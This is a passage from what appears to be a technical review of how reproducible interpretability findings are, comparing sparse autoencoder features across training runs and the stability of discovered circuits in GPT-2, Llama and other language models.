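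where $M$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings. TopK SAEs reached about 0.80 on Pythia-160M. That doesn't contradict the 42%, because an average similarity of 0.80 is not the same as 80% of features shared, and these SAEs had half as many features. Song and colleagues also chose each type's settings for the highest consistency, so 0.80 is close to a best case.

The 127 rarest features had an average similarity of 0.514, while the 33 most frequent had 0.964. Pairs of features with similar vectors also tended to have similar meanings. A language model rated how well the written explanations of paired features agreed, and the group with the most similar vectors scored 8.3 out of 10, while the group with the least similar scored 1.7.

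Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, varying only the starting weights, and estimated how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% in at most 5% of them. The unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation, and removing them barely affected the reconstruction. More training lowered the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

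Results differ on which type of SAE is most stable. Song and colleagues found TopK among the most consistent. Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, found it less stable than the older type, which penalises the total size of the activations. In the 2026 experiment, 81% of the older type's features were stable and almost none were unstable at a similar level of sparsity, but it explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, against 89% for TopK. Some of its stability may therefore come from fitting the activations less closely, as with a heavy ridge penalty. Song and colleagues' older-type SAEs had many rarely active features, which lowered their average consistency.

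Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and matched each to a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table gives results for the language model Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that applies the limit to a batch of inputs together. "Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder pairings agree.

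| SAE type | Tokens | Same partner | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| Older type | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| Older type | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| Older type | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, when the BatchTopK SAE shared hardly any features with it.

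The figures in the "same partner" column are probably too high. Ghosh and colleagues print three matched pairs for the older type, and in two of them the feature has the same position in both lists, which have at least 16,384 entries. That would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights. One of those two pairs has an average similarity below 0.2 and unrelated meanings, the word "average" in one SAE and mathematical formatting in the other. Agreement between the pairings may therefore partly reflect the shared starting point. If so, the experiment isolates the effect of data, and SAEs that also had different seeds would presumably share even less. However, the experiment changes the amount of data as well as the sample. Two SAEs trained on separate sets of 500 million tokens would show how much overlap is possible at that size.

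### Circuits

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, or of the connections between them, that is thought to carry out a particular task. In subject–verb agreement, a standard task, a language model has to continue "The book on the table" with a singular verb. To find the circuit, a program runs the model on this prompt and on a corrupted version, "The books on the table". For each connection, it estimates how much the model's answer would change if that connection carried its value from the corrupted run. It averages these scores over many prompts and keeps the connections with the largest averages.

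An analyst can run the circuit alone, with every other connection fixed at its corrupted value, and compare its outputs with the full model's. In that respect a circuit resembles a surrogate, although it consists of parts of the model itself. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe circuit discovery as statistical estimation from a sample of prompts. They compare circuits by the Jaccard index of their connections, which need no matching because they keep their identities from one run to the next.

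They searched for circuits for three tasks in GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, and changed the prompts in three ways. Bootstrap resampling draws prompts with replacement from the original set. The error column gives the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 44% |
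| New data sets from the same generator | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

With 20 connections per circuit, an index of 0.561 means that two circuits share about 14. Oddly, resampling the same prompts changes the circuit more than using new ones. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more stable under changes in the prompts than under sampling noise. But new data sets contain sampling noise too, and averages over two bootstrap samples should vary about as much as averages over two fresh samples of the same size. The gap may come from other differences, such as the number of prompts. The paraphrasing result also leaves out one of the tasks.

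The scores used to select a circuit's connections vary across prompts. For GPT-2, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was about half the mean, and with a common fast approximation it often exceeded the mean. Connections with scores close to the cut-off therefore enter or leave the circuit by chance, as nearly tied features do in LIME.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that a circuit should have an average index above 0.8, over at least 100 bootstrap samples, to be called stable. Small circuits have difficulty meeting this threshold. If two circuits of nine connections differ in one, the index is exactly 0.8, which is too low, and several of the circuits they found in Llama had fewer than nine. Those circuits also disagreed with the model on roughly 70% of inputs or more in two of the three tasks, so they would have been poor explanations even if they had been perfectly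 stable.

Some of the variation is sampling noise. In vision models, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found 20 circuits per class from samples of 8 to 128 images, and their overlap rose steadily with the sample size. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced the noise by changing the scoring formula. Circuits found from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much with the new formula as with the usual one.

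Larger samples don't make the explanation more stable when the wording of the prompts changes which circuit the model uses. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. The best explanation therefore changes with the template, as the slope of a linear surrogate for a curved function changes when it is refitted to a wider range of data. The high overlap for paraphrases in the 2025 results doesn't rule out such groups, because averaging over mixed templates can hide them.

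Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee. Their program deletes each example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, searches for a circuit in what remains, and repeats this many times. It keeps a component that appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the circuits, excludes one that is absent equally often, and leaves the rest undecided. The guarantee covers any

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

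additions, deletions or replacements of examples. With $\tau = 0.95$, deleting 90% of the examples each time protects against five changes, but deleting half protects against none. The guarantee therefore requires circuits fitted to very little data. It is also slightly weaker than Anani and colleagues' statement that each decision stays the same. Five changes can lower a component's share of the votes by up to 41 percentage points, from 95% to 54%, which preserves its majority but could leave it undecided. In their experiments, the certified circuits were usually smaller and more accurate than ordinary ones.

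### Whether several decompositions can be right

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. On this view, two SAEs can learn different features and both be right, much as equally accurate models can support different explanations.

Two sets of features can span the same space even if no feature in one closely matches any in the other. For example, the directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3 are perpendicular and span the same space as the three coordinate axes, but none has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any axis. A test with a threshold of 0.7 would find no matches. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2, where individual unstable features rarely reappeared between runs, but the unstable features in each run together spanned much the same space.

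Another experiment used artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs missed part of a known correct answer, so failure to reproduce a feature doesn't show that every decomposition is equally good.

The evidence that different circuits can be equally valid comes from comparing how they function. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that had to copy a word from earlier in the prompt, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough to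 recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect the difference in small networks that the researchers had trained to use two different rules. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search for a circuit picks one of many interchangeable ones.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which also varied choices such as how to corrupt the prompts, found the opposite on one model and one task, where the behaviour of its circuits was essentially uncorrelated. These circuits were still more stable than random ones of the same size, with an instability of 0.27 against 0.42. Different circuits are therefore sometimes interchangeable, but an analyst has to test whether they are.

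Quantities that average over a circuit can be more stable than its parts. *CircuitSteer* (2026) resampled its examples and found that the circuits' connections overlapped by 0.58 to 0.77, while the vectors it derived from the circuits to steer the model's behaviour had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. The differences in connections may not matter to someone who only wants to steer the model.

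Song and colleagues reply that a decomposition is much more useful if others can reproduce it. Interpreting thousands of features takes a lot of work, and researchers have to start again if the next SAE has different ones. Others can't confirm a finding about a feature that their own SAE doesn't contain, and if the training data are private, they can't check the original either. Publishing the trained SAE partly solves this, because anyone can then examine the same features. But that only lets them check claims about the SAE, and a claim that the network itself relies on a feature needs evidence from more than one run.

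A readable explanation of a feature is not enough evidence that the model learned it. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, automatically written explanations of the features could still score well, but the share of stable features fell sharply.
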